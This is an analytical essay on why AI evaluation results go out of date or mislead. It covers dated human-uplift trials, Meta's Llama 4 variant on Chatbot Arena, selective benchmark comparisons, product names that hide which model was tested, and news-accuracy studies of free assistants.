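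Newer models would probably remove some of the obstacles participants faced. The models often made technical errors in one of the tasks, and Hong and colleagues note that specialised AI tools released since make fewer errors of that kind. Other obstacles had less to do with the models. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video shows how to do something by hand. 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, so they never asked a model to look at their work. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst that frontier models could enable.

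The type of task matters too, so the models' age may not fully explain why AI helped so little in the laboratory. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports a much larger benefit for novices on biology problems solved at a computer. Their accuracy rose from about 5% to over 17% with AI. The study describes this as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure appears to be a ratio of odds. Accuracy itself rose about 3.4-fold.

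### Titles, conclusions and headlines

METR put "Early-2025 AI" in its title, and Hong and colleagues put "Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance" in theirs. The Oxford team's title, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, includes neither a date nor a model. The University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026) still lists the paper as *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*. That title makes a broader claim, stating a finding about language models in general in the present tense.

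According to Science News, the Oxford team properly limited the paper's conclusion to the models it had tested, saying they weren't ready for use with patients. But the university's press release, by Bean and colleagues, makes a claim about large language models in general. It doesn't name the three models or say when the trial took place. It refers to "large language models like ChatGPT" and quotes Rebecca Payne, the trial's lead doctor, saying that "AI just isn't ready to take on the role of the physician".

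Journalists mostly kept the broad wording. 404 Media's headline, *Chatbots Make Terrible Doctors, New Study Finds*, refers to chatbots in general, though the article names the three models. A Reuters report in The Express Tribune (2026) begins by stating that asking "AI" about symptoms doesn't help patients make better decisions than other methods. Science News did better by naming the models and giving the trial's date. Someone who read only the headlines would have had no reason to think the findings came from 2024 models.

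Although METR put a date in its title, later accounts still described the result loosely or wrongly. The summary in Bowley's *METR's developer productivity research* (2026) gives the year and says that the developers were experienced, but calls the technology simply "GenAI". Bowley was correcting posts that had misread the follow-up as proof of an 18% productivity boost. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a research review, makes the opposite mistake, stating that the follow-up left the original group's estimate "essentially unchanged" when it had moved from 19% slower to 18% faster. METR's wording may have contributed, since a hurried reader could take "a speedup of -18%" for a slowdown.

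Hong and colleagues conclude in their abstract that "mid-2025 LLMs did not substantially increase novice completion of complex laboratory procedures", so anyone who quotes the sentence also quotes the date. METR's abstract gives dates too, but its most quotable line, "AI tooling slowed developers down", doesn't include them. A date also can't replace a list of models, since both strong and weak models were available in mid-2025.

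### What outlasts a score

Ehud Reiter argues in *Comparing performance of LLMs is not very interesting* that the scores of particular models are the part of such studies that goes out of date soonest. In the Oxford trial, his example, people using GPT-4o identified a relevant condition 42% to 54% of the time, and people using Command R+ did so 34% to 40% of the time. (These ranges are higher than the figures in the press, perhaps because of a different way of counting answers.) Both models are now obsolete, and the difference between them doesn't show that GPT-5.4 would beat Cohere's later model, Command A.

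Reiter finds the best score in the set more useful, because it shows how close anyone was to solving the problem. Even people with GPT-4o did worse than the control group, which succeeded 55% to 67% of the time. But Reiter is most interested in a failure that all the models share. All three did much better with the full scenario than with what people told them, so the problem probably wasn't specific to one developer's model. Reiter concludes that such qualitative insights stay valid much longer than scores.

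That is probably true on average, but a shared failure can disappear too. Language models once commonly missed facts in the middle of long documents, and Queen and Zou found that this fault had largely gone by September 2026. Developers may likewise train chatbots to question patients well. The lesson of the Oxford trial most likely to last is that a health service can't predict from a chatbot's score on written cases how patients will fare with it. That would still hold for a better model, because researchers would need a trial with people to find out that it was better.

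Reiter adds that anyone who says GPT-5.4 does much better at this task needs solid experimental data. The same standard should apply to anyone who cites the trial in late 2026 as evidence that chatbots still give patients no advantage over a search engine.

### Trial designs that age better

Researchers can find a shared failure only if they test several models, but splitting participants among more models makes each comparison less precise. If the Oxford team divided its participants equally between three models and a control, each group had about 325 people. With success rates near 35% and one scenario per person, two groups of that size can differ by about 7 percentage points by chance. With seven models and a control, each group would have about 162 people, and the gap due to chance could be about 10 points. For a fixed budget, testing two or three models from different developers is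 usually better than testing many.

Testing the models alone on the participants' tasks takes little extra work and shows where a failure arises. Without that step, the Oxford team could have reported only that people did badly with chatbots, not whether the cause was poor medical knowledge or poor communication. A large Chinese trial also includes this step. According to the registry entry that Syfrah reproduces, participants guess what is wrong in one of 48 cases, consult either DeepSeek or a search engine, and then revise their answer. The researchers also gave the cases to four models and 33 experienced physicians. Veeva, another site that copies registry entries, lists 6,360 participants for what appears to be the same trial.

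The initial guess in that design shows how much each person's answer changed after using the tool. The physicians' scores show how hard the cases are, and won't go out of date when a new model appears. This approach works less well for practical skills. A language model can't handle a pipette, so a team like Hong and colleagues could test the models without people only on the written parts of the work.

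Once the tasks and marking rules exist, researchers can run them on newer models just before publication. Kopka and colleagues collected their first data in January 2025 and added new models in four more rounds, the last on 23 January 2026, about a month before their paper came out. Each extra model or setting took 450 queries. The Oxford team would have needed far fewer queries to run its ten scenarios on GPT-5.2, and could have reported the result in a paragraph.

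Such a paragraph would have answered part of Roose's objection. If GPT-5.2 alone had still chosen the right action only 56% of the time, readers would have had good reason to doubt that a newer model would fix the problem. If it had scored 90%, the authors could have warned that their result for that outcome might be out of date. Neither result would have shown how well people do with GPT-5.2.

Peer review need not delay a rerun for long. The test of ChatGPT Health appeared in *Nature Medicine* 47 days after the product's launch, and Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) says that the journal fast-tracked it. The Oxford trial came out in the same journal more than a year after its participants had finished, although *Bot-ched advice* had reported its results the previous July. Other teams can do the rerun only if the original researchers specify exactly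 what they tested. Bin Tareaf and colleagues report that only half of the medical trials that named a model specified the version, compared with 83% of studies that compare models.

Updating the human half of the result requires new participants. Bin Tareaf and colleagues suggest designing a trial so that the model can be replaced. A team could open a new group when a much stronger model comes out, while still recruiting for the old model and the control. It should compare the new group only with people who joined in the same period, because participants also get better at using AI. It should also register in advance what will trigger a new group, such as a gain of 10 ECI points. Otherwise it could keep adding models until one gave the result it wanted.

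The old model may not stay available long enough for this. OpenAI phased out the model used in the Oxford trial, and a developer can withdraw a model while a study is still recruiting. Open-weight models such as Llama 3 are safer in this respect because researchers can keep their own copy.

Recruiting the control group may become the harder problem, as METR discovered. METR is considering shorter experiments with higher pay, and fixed tasks that developers can't hold back. It could also assign each developer to use AI for all tasks or none, which would stop them from choosing tasks based on the random assignment, but even more of them might refuse to take part. A trial that compares a new model with an older one would avoid asking anyone to give up AI. It couldn't measure AI's total effect on productivity, but it would show whether the newer model makes people faster, which METR's two experiments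 could not.

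## Chatbot Arena and Llama 4: reporting the best of many variants

Trials that finish after newer models have come out tend to understate what AI can do. A developer can overstate it by testing many versions of a model and publishing only the best score. This practice became the subject of a public dispute in April 2025 involving Chatbot Arena (a voting website now called Arena) and Llama 4 (a family of models from Meta).

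### How votes become ratings

Arena's visitors compare answers from two models and can vote for one, declare a tie or reject both. They can continue the conversation before voting. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) explains that Arena chooses the two models and hides their names until after the vote, so visitors can't favour a model for its reputation.

Counting wins would reward models that happened to meet weak opponents. Arena instead uses the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method that finds the set of ratings that best explains all the votes together. On Arena's scale:

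chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^((B's rating − A's rating) / 400))

Two models with equal ratings each win half the time. A 400-point lead means odds of about 10 to 1, according to *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026), which counts a tie as half a win for each side. A 100-point lead means winning 64% of the time, and a 10-point lead means winning about 51%.

### The Llama 4 entry

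Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, a model with downloadable weights, in early April 2025. The company's announcement, which Willison quotes, praised Maverick's performance for its cost, "with an experimental chat version scoring ELO of 1417 on LMArena". That score put Meta second on Arena, then called LMArena, according to The Verge Today's *Meta llama 4 maverick benchmarks gaming*.

The second-place model differed from the one Meta had released. Two days after the launch, LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that the entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". It also published more than 2,000 of the entry's contests, in which the model consistently gave long, heavily formatted answers with many emoticons, as The Decoder (2025) reported. A Meta spokesperson replied that the company experiments with "all types of custom variants".

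LMArena then tested the downloadable version. It ranked below GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and came 32nd according to a social media post reproduced in Techedt's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*. Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* page gives the released model an ECI of 132, 15th of the 101 models tracked at the time. The two rankings measure different things, but neither supports calling the released model the second best in the world.

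Meta disclosed that the high-scoring version was experimental, but a reader who saw the score in a description of Maverick could easily assume it was Maverick's own.

Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist at the time, later told the *Financial Times* that the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. However, he said he had had almost nothing to do with Meta's language models since the first Llama, according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*. His remarks are therefore weaker evidence than Arena's two test results.

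### Private tests of many variants

Later that month, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) argued in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Arena's rules favoured a few large developers. Using data on 2 million contests and 243 models from 42 developers, they found that developers could test several unreleased variants at once under codenames and publish only their preferred variant's score.

Singh and colleagues counted 27 private variants from Meta, 10 from Google and none from academic labs on Arena between January and March 2025. Another 16 on Arena's separate leaderboard for image tasks brought Meta's total to 43. They identified each variant's developer by asking the model, and accepted the answer if it consistently named the same one. Models can be wrong about this, so 27 is an estimate. The three months also covered the run-up to Llama 4, which may make Meta look more unusual than it would over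 a full year. The abstract on the NeurIPS conference website attributes the 27 variants to "one provider" without naming Meta.

Several of the paper's authors worked for Cohere, which competes with these companies. They disclosed this and said they started the study after noticing that Arena was showing one of Cohere's models less often than proprietary ones.

Singh and colleagues couldn't see the private variants' scores, so they ran an experiment on Arena itself. They submitted two copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B without telling the operators that the copies were identical. One scored 1069 and the other 1052, with four models between them. Two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them. In both cases, Cohere could have gained several places by publishing only the higher score.

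The paper also simulates the benefit of testing more variants, but it gives inconsistent results. The gain is about 100 points for 10 variants in a summary box, but about 50 points for 20 variants in the main text.

### Unequal access to data

Testing more variants also gives a developer more data, because the developer receives visitors' requests to any model it runs on its own servers. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI received 20.4% of all Arena data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%. Some models also appeared far more often than others. On its busiest day, a model from Google or OpenAI took part in up to 34% of contests, compared with 3.3% for the start-up Reka.

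Past requests are useful to developers because visitors repeat some of them. Of the requests made in December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word the next month. To measure how much a developer could gain from training on Arena data, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a small model on different mixtures of data and compared them with Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 requests taken from Arena. The copy trained without Arena data won 23.5% of the time, and the one trained on 70% Arena data won 49.9%. Their scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, were almost the same, at 66.5% and 65.9%, so the Arena data had made the model better at Arena's requests without making it more knowledgeable.

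The result doesn't show how many Arena points a developer would gain. Arena objected that another language model, rather than people, did the judging in this experiment. Singh and colleagues point out that ArenaHard scores correlate very closely with Arena rankings, but that correlation may not hold for a model trained specifically on Arena data.

Arena also disputed the data shares, saying open models accounted for 40.9%, not 8.8%. Most of this disagreement is about whether "open" includes models with only open weights. The paper gives 8.9% for fully open-source models and 29.7% for models with only open weights, or 38.6% combined.

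### The operators' defence

Arena denied having a secret policy. It said that its rules for testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could submit as many variants as Arena had room for. It also said it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025, two to three times as many as for xAI or OpenAI. But public rules don't guarantee equal access, and The Decoder reports that Arena's operators acknowledged their support for developers may vary.

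Arena pointed out that the identical copies' margins of error overlapped, so the 17-point difference between them was statistical noise. This is correct, but it doesn't answer the objection, because a developer that submits the same model twice and publishes the higher score benefits from that noise.

The stronger part of the defence is that the benefit is small. Arena's simulation found a gain of only about 11 points after testing 50 identical variants with 3,000 votes each. We can check this figure with a short calculation.

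### How much luck can add

Suppose a developer submits N equally good variants. Each measured rating is the true rating plus a random error, because Arena has only a limited number of votes. If the errors are independent and follow a normal distribution with standard deviation s, the highest measured rating will on average exceed the true one by:

expected excess = s × N × ∫ x Φ(x)^(N−1) φ(x) dx

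Here x is the winner's error in units of s, φ(x) is the probability density of that error, and Φ(x)^(N−1) is the chance that all the other variants have smaller errors. The factor N is there because any variant could be the winner. *Order statistics for normal distributions* (Cook, 2022) gives the general formula, which a computer can evaluate. The excess is about 1.5s for 10 variants and 2.0s for 27.

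To convert this into rating points, we need s. If a variant has 3,000 votes against equally strong opponents, with no ties, its win rate has a standard error of 0.9 percentage points. Near a 50% win rate, each percentage point is worth about 7 rating points, so s is about 6.3 points. With 1,000 votes, s is about 11 points, which roughly matches the margins of error on Cohere's two identical copies.

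| Equally good variants tested | Expected excess | With 1,000 votes each | With 3,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56s | 6 points | 4 points |
| 10 | 1.54s | 17 points | 10 points |
| 27 | 2.00s | 22 points | 13 points |
| 50 | 2.25s | 25 points | 14 points |

For 50 variants with 3,000 votes each, this calculation gives 14 points, close to Arena's 11. The difference may come from ties, which reduce the noise. Arena is therefore right that luck adds far less than 100 points. Luck would add 100 points with ten identical variants only if s were about 65, which is the noise from fewer than 30 votes per variant.

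A gain of 13 points would hardly matter to users, who would prefer the model 52% of the time instead of 50%. It can still matter for a developer's publicity because it can raise the model's rank. Four other models scored between Cohere's two identical copies, which were 17 points apart.

The excess also shrinks if Arena keeps collecting votes on the winner, because the new votes played no part in choosing it. Suppose the winner of 27 variants has a 13-point excess after 3,000 votes. If Arena pools old and new votes, the expected excess falls to about 8 points after 2,000 new votes and about 1 point after 27,000. If it counts only the new votes, the expected excess is zero, although the rating will be noisy until there are enough of them.

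### When the variants really differ

Developers rarely submit identical variants. They may train one to give longer answers and another to code well, so some variants may be better than others at winning votes. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note from Arena's operators, argues that the simulation in *The Leaderboard Illusion* confuses these real differences with luck. It also argues that helping developers find their best variant is part of a benchmark's purpose.

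The calculation can separate the two. Suppose the variants' true ratings also follow a normal distribution, with standard deviation t, and c is the multiplier from the table, such as 2.0 for 27 variants. On average, the winner's score exceeds the true average of all the variants by:

total lead = c × √(t² + s²)

real part of the lead = c × t² / √(t² + s²)

With 27 variants and 3,000 votes each, s is 6.3. If t is 20, the winner will score about 42 points above the average, of which about 38 points reflect a real advantage and 4 are luck. If the developer releases the winner, the advertised score is therefore about 4 points too high. If it releases an average variant but advertises the winner's score, that score is about 42 points too high for the model customers get.

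More votes would not correct that second error, because they would only measure the wrong model more precisely. The Llama 4 entry had this problem. Luck is very unlikely to explain a fall from second place to 32nd, especially given the entry's distinctive style. Arena had probably measured the experimental model's appeal quite well, but Meta had released a different model.

Part of the 38-point difference between Cohere's two larger variants is probably also real. The difference is about 2.2 times its standard error, if Arena's margins are 95% intervals. Singh and colleagues chose these two variants because each did slightly better on different benchmarks, and developers face a similar choice before a release.

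Even when a developer releases the winning variant, the selection can mislead readers about what has improved. Choosing among 27 variants by votes favors whatever visitors like, which may include a friendly tone or neat formatting as well as correct answers. The winner could be rated higher than the other variants yet be no better at medicine or law.

### What Arena allows now

The current rules in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* address the Llama 4 problem. A developer that wants a leaderboard score before a model's public release must confirm in writing that the model tested is identical to the one it will release. If the two differ, Arena removes the model until it can retest it. The developer must also keep the model available for at least 30 days.

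Arena still lets developers test several unreleased variants, as far as its capacity allows, and withdraw them without publishing their scores. When a developer releases one of them, Arena marks its score as preliminary until enough fresh votes come in. Arena doesn't specify the number in its current rules. Under an earlier policy, LMArena required 2,000 fresh votes, but applied the label only if the developer had tested more than ten models in parallel.

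Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to go further by permanently publishing the scores of all private variants and limiting how many each developer could test, suggesting a maximum of three at a time. Arena has adopted neither proposal, but it does keep a public list of the models it retires from voting, which they had also requested. According to its rules, Arena usually shows public models equally often, with some adjustments, and its calculations correct for any differences.

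Arena has a commercial reason to keep developers happy because it sells evaluations to AI companies. This business was bringing in $100 million a year by June 2026, according to *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses, just became a 100 million dollar business* (Constantin, 2026). There is no evidence that these payments affect the ratings, but the companies that would lose most from a ban on withdrawing poor scores may also be Arena's customers.

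### Selective comparisons in announcements

Developers can also make a model look better without testing extra variants, by choosing which models to compare it with. In March 2024, Anthropic announced that Claude 3 Opus had beaten GPT-4 on a range of benchmarks. On one coding test, Claude 3 Opus scored 84.9% and GPT-4 scored 67%. But Chan points out in *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?* that the GPT-4 scores came from OpenAI's announcement a year earlier. OpenAI had since released GPT-4 Turbo, which beat Claude 3 Opus on more than half of the benchmarks where Chan found scores for both models.

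Chan doesn't accuse Anthropic of dishonesty. Using OpenAI's published scores was reasonable, and a footnote mentioned that other researchers had reported higher ones. Chan also thought that Claude 3 was slightly better. Still, a reader who wanted to know whether Claude had overtaken OpenAI's best model got a comparison with an old one. Here the bias came from the choice of competing model rather than the choice of Anthropic's own model.

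Test settings can have a similar effect, as in OpenAI's announcement of GPT-4o two months later. OpenAI reported that GPT-4o scored 88.7% on MMLU when it reasoned step by step, but compared this with scores that other models had achieved without such reasoning. Tested under the same conditions as those models, GPT-4o scored 87.2%, which reduced its lead over Claude 3 Opus (86.8%) from 1.9 points to 0.4. The caption stated how OpenAI had tested GPT-4o but didn't make clear that the other models had been tested differently.

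In a more recent dispute, Alejandro Cuadron ran SWE-bench Verified, the software-repair test, on OpenAI's reasoning model o1 and got a much lower score than OpenAI had reported (Reiter, 2025). Reiter says OpenAI had changed the set-up in a way that "could perhaps be justified", but that made comparisons with other systems on the leaderboard meaningless. Cuadron's score isn't necessarily the correct one, because an outsider may fail to get a model's best performance. The two scores measure different things, so a leaderboard that mixes them can rank the wrong model first.

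The number of attempts can matter even more. Suppose a model has a 40% chance of solving a task on each attempt. If a developer gives it five independent attempts per task and counts a task as solved if any succeeds, the score rises to 92%. The gain would usually be smaller in practice, since a model that fails a hard task once is likely to fail it again, but it would still be unfair to compare the result with that of a rival given only one attempt per task. Five attempts are reasonable for programming work where software can check each answer automatically, but not for a patient who asks a chatbot one question and can't tell which of five answers is right.

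### Remedies and what they cost

Publishing every variant's score would show readers how many variants the developer tried and how much their scores differed. The main drawback is that developers would reveal unfinished work to competitors. Some might stop using public leaderboards for early tests and choose their variants in private, where outsiders couldn't count them. Publishing only the number of variants would reveal much less, and readers could still use it to estimate how much luck might have raised the reported score.

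Retesting the winner on fresh data removes the effect of luck, and the developer doesn't have to disclose anything. On a voting site, it also takes relatively few extra votes. Testing 27 variants with 3,000 votes each takes 81,000 votes, and retesting the winner adds 3,000. On a benchmark with fixed questions, someone has to write new questions of similar difficulty and keep them private, which can be expensive. Fresh votes from the same visitors also don't measure whether a model that has learned to please them is good at other work.

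Equal settings may suit one model badly, so developers should report two scores when they can, one under the same conditions as the rivals and one with the best set-up they found. OpenAI had both numbers for GPT-4o, so it could have listed 87.2% next to the rivals' scores and 88.7% on a separate line without any more testing. A developer that can't rerun its rivals' models should at least give each one's snapshot, test date, settings and number of attempts.

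Outside evaluators have less reason to favour one developer, and they can test all the models in the same way. But they need money and access, and may depend on the developers for both. They may also be less skilled at running a particular model, which may explain Cuadron's result. An outside score is most useful when the evaluator publishes its set-up, so that the developer can point out mistakes and others can repeat the test.

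None of these steps helps if the evaluator tests one model and the public gets another. With open weights, anyone can download the released model and check, as Arena did with Maverick. With a closed model, outsiders can compare the two versions' answers to the same requests, but they can't inspect the weights, so Arena's rule depends largely on the developer's written assurance.

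## ChatGPT and other product names that cover several models

Even when a developer releases exactly the model it tested, readers may not know which model a later study used. ChatGPT is a service that OpenAI has run on GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o, GPT-5 and newer models since November 2022. A study that reports only that "ChatGPT scored 60%" could be about any of them.

### How one name comes to cover several models

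The model behind a product name like ChatGPT depends on the date of the test and the user's plan. For example, free users get GPT-6 Luna, while subscribers on higher plans get GPT-6 Sol. Two subscribers with the same model may also use different levels of reasoning effort.

Some products choose a model for each request. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, ChatGPT had a router that sent simple requests to a fast model and difficult ones to a slower reasoning model. Free users who reached their usage limit got a smaller model. An evaluator who pasted 200 lease questions into the chat window might have tested three models without knowing which one answered each question.

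Evaluators can avoid most of this ambiguity by using the developer's API, where they can request a dated snapshot of a model and set the effort level. But the results then apply to that snapshot and not to the app, which adds its own instructions and tools. Someone who wants to know what ChatGPT tells tenants has to test the app, and should record the date, the plan and any model name the app displays.

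### GPT-4 and the prime numbers

In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) compared the March and June 2023 snapshots of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In an early version of the paper, they asked the snapshots whether each of 500 numbers was prime, with instructions to think step by step. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, according to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*. The result seemed to confirm many users' suspicion that OpenAI had weakened GPT-4 to save money. OpenAI denied doing so.

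Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, pointed out that all 500 numbers were prime, so the correct answer was always "yes". They tried 500 composite numbers and found that the March snapshot almost always answered "prime" and the June snapshot almost always answered "composite". In most cases neither did the arithmetic. The March snapshot would list the possible factors and then reject them all without dividing.

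Suppose a test asks whether each of ten numbers is prime, and all ten are. A model that calls every number prime scores 10 out of 10. If an update makes it call every number composite, it scores 0, and its ability seems to have vanished. Adding ten composites to the test gives both versions 10 out of 20, which shows that neither can tell primes from composites.

Chen and colleagues later added 500 composites, and this revised test produced the widely quoted fall from 84.0% to 51.1%. The June score is about what a model would get by always answering "composite", and the model gave that answer for about 99% of the numbers. The March score is weaker evidence of skill than it looks, because it depends on which composites are in the test. The researchers drew them at random from between 1,000 and 20,000, where about two-thirds of composites are even or end in 5, so a model could do well by looking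 only at the last digit.

| Way of answering | Primes only | Half primes, half random composites | Half primes, half composites without small factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "prime" | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| Always "composite" | 0% | 50% | 50% |
| "Composite" if the last digit is even or 5, otherwise "prime" | 100% | 84% | 50% |
| Dividing correctly | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The last-digit rule scores 84%, the same as GPT-4 in March. GPT-4's score is therefore weak evidence that it can test for primes, though this doesn't prove that it used the rule. The rule would also explain why Narayanan and Kapoor found no such ability, since they had excluded composites with any factor below 30. A fair test needs composite numbers, but a model can still identify easy ones with a shortcut.

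### Lost ability or changed behaviour

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish a model's capability (what it can do) from its behaviour (what it does in response to a particular prompt). Developers build most of a model's capabilities during months of expensive initial training, then regularly adjust its behaviour through cheaper fine-tuning. A sudden change in scores is therefore more likely to reflect new behaviour than lost capability.

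The revised paper supports this explanation. Chen and colleagues ran two mathematics tests with and without the instruction to think step by step. The second test was to count the "happy" numbers in a short range. A number is happy if repeatedly replacing it with the sum of the squares of its digits eventually gives 1. For example, 13 is happy because 1² + 3² = 10 and 1² + 0² = 1.

| Test and prompt | GPT-4, March 2023 | GPT-4, June 2023 |
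|---|---|---|
| Primes and composites, plain prompt | 59.6% | 51.0% |
| Primes and composites, step by step | 84.0% | 51.1% |
| Happy numbers, plain prompt | 27.0% | 32.0% |
| Happy numbers, step by step | 83.6% | 35.2% |

With the plain prompt, the June snapshot was slightly better at counting happy numbers. It fell far behind only when the prompt asked for steps, because it did not follow the instruction. The average reply about primes shrank from 638 characters in the earlier snapshot to 4 in June. The happy-number result is harder to dismiss than the one about primes, since the correct count varies and giving the same answer every time would not score 84%. People who relied on the prompt that asked for steps got much worse answers in June, whether or not the model still had the underlying ability. Showing that it did would require a prompt that restored the June snapshot's score.

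In the programming test, the choice of measure reversed the conclusion. Chen and colleagues gave 50 easy problems to GPT-4 and sent its replies straight to an automatic judge. The share that ran and passed fell from 52% to 10% with the June snapshot, which added formatting marks around its code. With the extra text removed, the share of correct solutions rose from 52% to 70%. Software that ran GPT-4's replies directly would have broken, while a programmer copying code from the replies would have seen an improvement.

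The paper therefore gives good evidence that "GPT-4" behaved differently in March and June, but not that OpenAI had made it less capable. Narayanan and Kapoor add that Zaharia confirmed the team wasn't alleging deliberate degradation.

### Pooling studies of "GPT-4"

A shared name also causes problems in a meta-analysis, which pools results from separate studies into one estimate. In 2026 Leung, Johnson and McRae published a meta-analysis on language models in mental health care, with one pooled estimate for GPT-4 and another for GPT-3.5, each based on four studies. Zhang (2026), in *Same Name, Moving Target*, objected that the name "GPT-4" had covered several snapshots between the model's release and the end of the review's search in March 2026. Studies that reported only "ChatGPT" might have used yet other models. Zhang wrote that the pooled estimate "corresponds to no single system a clinician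 could deploy".

Johnson, Leung and Chan (2026), in *Authors' Reply*, agreed that the snapshots may differ, but said that the treatments in a health meta-analysis are rarely identical either. They described their estimate as an average across closely related models. They also corrected Zhang's claim that they had extracted only each model's name and type. Their appendix has a field for each study's test date and identifies the snapshot for several studies. Where a study didn't report these details, they recorded them as missing.

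A meta-analysis of talking therapy averages over therapists with different skills, and the average still helps a health service decide whether to offer therapy because the service can hire therapists like those in the studies. A clinic that buys access to GPT-4, however, gets a particular snapshot, and OpenAI keeps old snapshots available for only a limited time. The pooled figure is therefore a reasonable summary of how models called GPT-4 did in past studies, but a poor forecast of how the next model a clinic buys will perform.

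Zhang's main evidence that the snapshots differ is the fall from 84% to 51% on prime numbers, which is weaker evidence than it looks. The US medical licensing exam is a closer comparison. Chen and colleagues found that GPT-4's score on it fell by only about 4 points, but about 12% of its answers had changed, so the June snapshot had corrected some errors and introduced others.

Zhang quotes the meta-analysis's statement that GPT-4 "had the higher pooled sensitivity", meaning that it identified a larger share of the people who had a condition. Sensitivity is measured only on people who have the condition, just as the original prime-number test used only primes. Suppose a model flags 70 of 100 depressed patients and 10 of 100 healthy people. After an update, it flags people more readily, including 90 of the depressed patients and 30 of the healthy people. Its sensitivity has risen from 70%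 to 90%, but it still classifies 160 of the 200 people correctly.

Johnson and colleagues accept that the higher sensitivity is not evidence that GPT-4 was superior, since they never formally compared the two groups. Zhang had asked for that caveat in the abstract, and also suggested checking how the results change when studies with no reported version are treated separately. With four studies per group, this would reveal little, because any difference could equally come from the patients or the prompts. Listing the snapshot and test date beside each study's result would be more useful, but many papers don't report them.

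### Free assistants and the news

Evaluators who want to know what the public gets have good reason to test a product under its ordinary name and settings. *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) did this across 18 countries and 14 languages. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, ran the study with the BBC and 21 other broadcasters.

Between 24 May and 10 June 2025, the broadcasters asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 30 questions based on real audience searches, such as "Who is the Pope?" Journalists who didn't know which assistant had written each answer then rated 2,709 of them for accuracy, sourcing, context, editorialising and the separation of fact from opinion. They called a problem "significant" if, for example, an error could materially mislead a reader.

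They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. Sourcing problems were the most common, affecting 31% of the answers, often because the cited page didn't support the claim. Significant accuracy problems affected 20%, and some of those answers had sourcing problems too. Several assistants still named Francis as pope weeks after his death, and Copilot did so in an answer that also gave the date he died.

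| Free assistant | Model behind it | Any significant problem | Significant sourcing problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | GPT-4o | 36% | 24% |
| Copilot | Not identified | 37% | 15% |
| Gemini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 76% | 72% |
| Perplexity | Not identified | 30% | 15% |

Gemini accounts for much of the headline figure, which would be about 34% without it. The overall rate clearly depends on the assistant, although EBU (2025) announced that the problem is "not tied to language, market or AI assistant". That description is fair for accuracy, where all four assistants had significant problems in 18% to 22% of answers.

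The EBU chose free versions to match the default and probably most common experience, and because it thinks people should get accurate news whether or not they pay. That choice suits a claim about the public. But the study weights the assistants equally, although people use some more than others. If ChatGPT received 70% of news questions and the others 10% each, the overall rate weighted by use would be about 40%.

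Every prompt in the test also asked the assistant to use a particular broadcaster's sources where possible, which few people do. Broadcasters that normally block AI companies from their websites lifted the blocks during the test, so the assistants may have had better material than usual.

None of this supports a conclusion about the best AI available in mid-2025. GPT-4o was a year old, and OpenAI's reasoning model o1, released the previous December, scored 14 points higher on the ECI. A stronger model might have made fewer errors, but we can't tell how many fewer from the ECI, because it doesn't measure whether a cited page supports a claim. The EBU goes too far on its web page about the study when it says that "AI routinely misrepresents news content" on any platform tested, without mentioning that the platforms were free versions.

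### Comparing rounds when the tier changes

The BBC had run a smaller study in December 2024, and the share of answers with significant problems in its tests fell from 51% in that study to 37% in 2025. But the BBC used paid versions of ChatGPT, Copilot and Perplexity in the first round and free versions in the second. If the paid versions were better, the assistants improved by more than those 14 percentage points. The EBU also notes that the second round's questions had to be chosen further ahead and were less likely to concern fast-moving stories, which assistants handle badly. That difference would exaggerate the improvement.

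ChatGPT's accuracy did not improve between the BBC's two rounds of testing, but both rounds used GPT-4o, so the result doesn't show that progress stalled across newer models. The name GPT-4o also doesn't identify the snapshot, so the model may have changed between the rounds.

The EBU said in 2025 it wanted to continue the research on a rolling basis, but it doesn't appear to have published another round. In July 2026, Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still relied on the 45% figure. A month later, OpenAI gave ChatGPT's free users GPT-5.6 Luna, which scores 27 ECI points higher than GPT-4o. The 45% figure is therefore poor evidence of how often free assistants get the news wrong in late 2026.

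*Reading Today's Headlines Through AI*, a newer study from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), gives a partial update. For two weeks in February 2026, the researchers asked six chatbots 150 multiple-choice questions a day, which they wrote from that day's BBC reporting in six regional services. Gemini 3 Flash answered 95.6% correctly, Grok 4 95.0% and Gemini 3 Pro 93.7%.

These scores don't show that the 45% problem rate has fallen to about 5%. Picking the right option is easier than writing a complete answer, and the scores don't measure whether the sources support what the chatbot says. Gemini 3 Flash did slightly better than Gemini 3 Pro in the study, so a more expensive tier isn't always better for news.

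### Measuring drift with a frozen test

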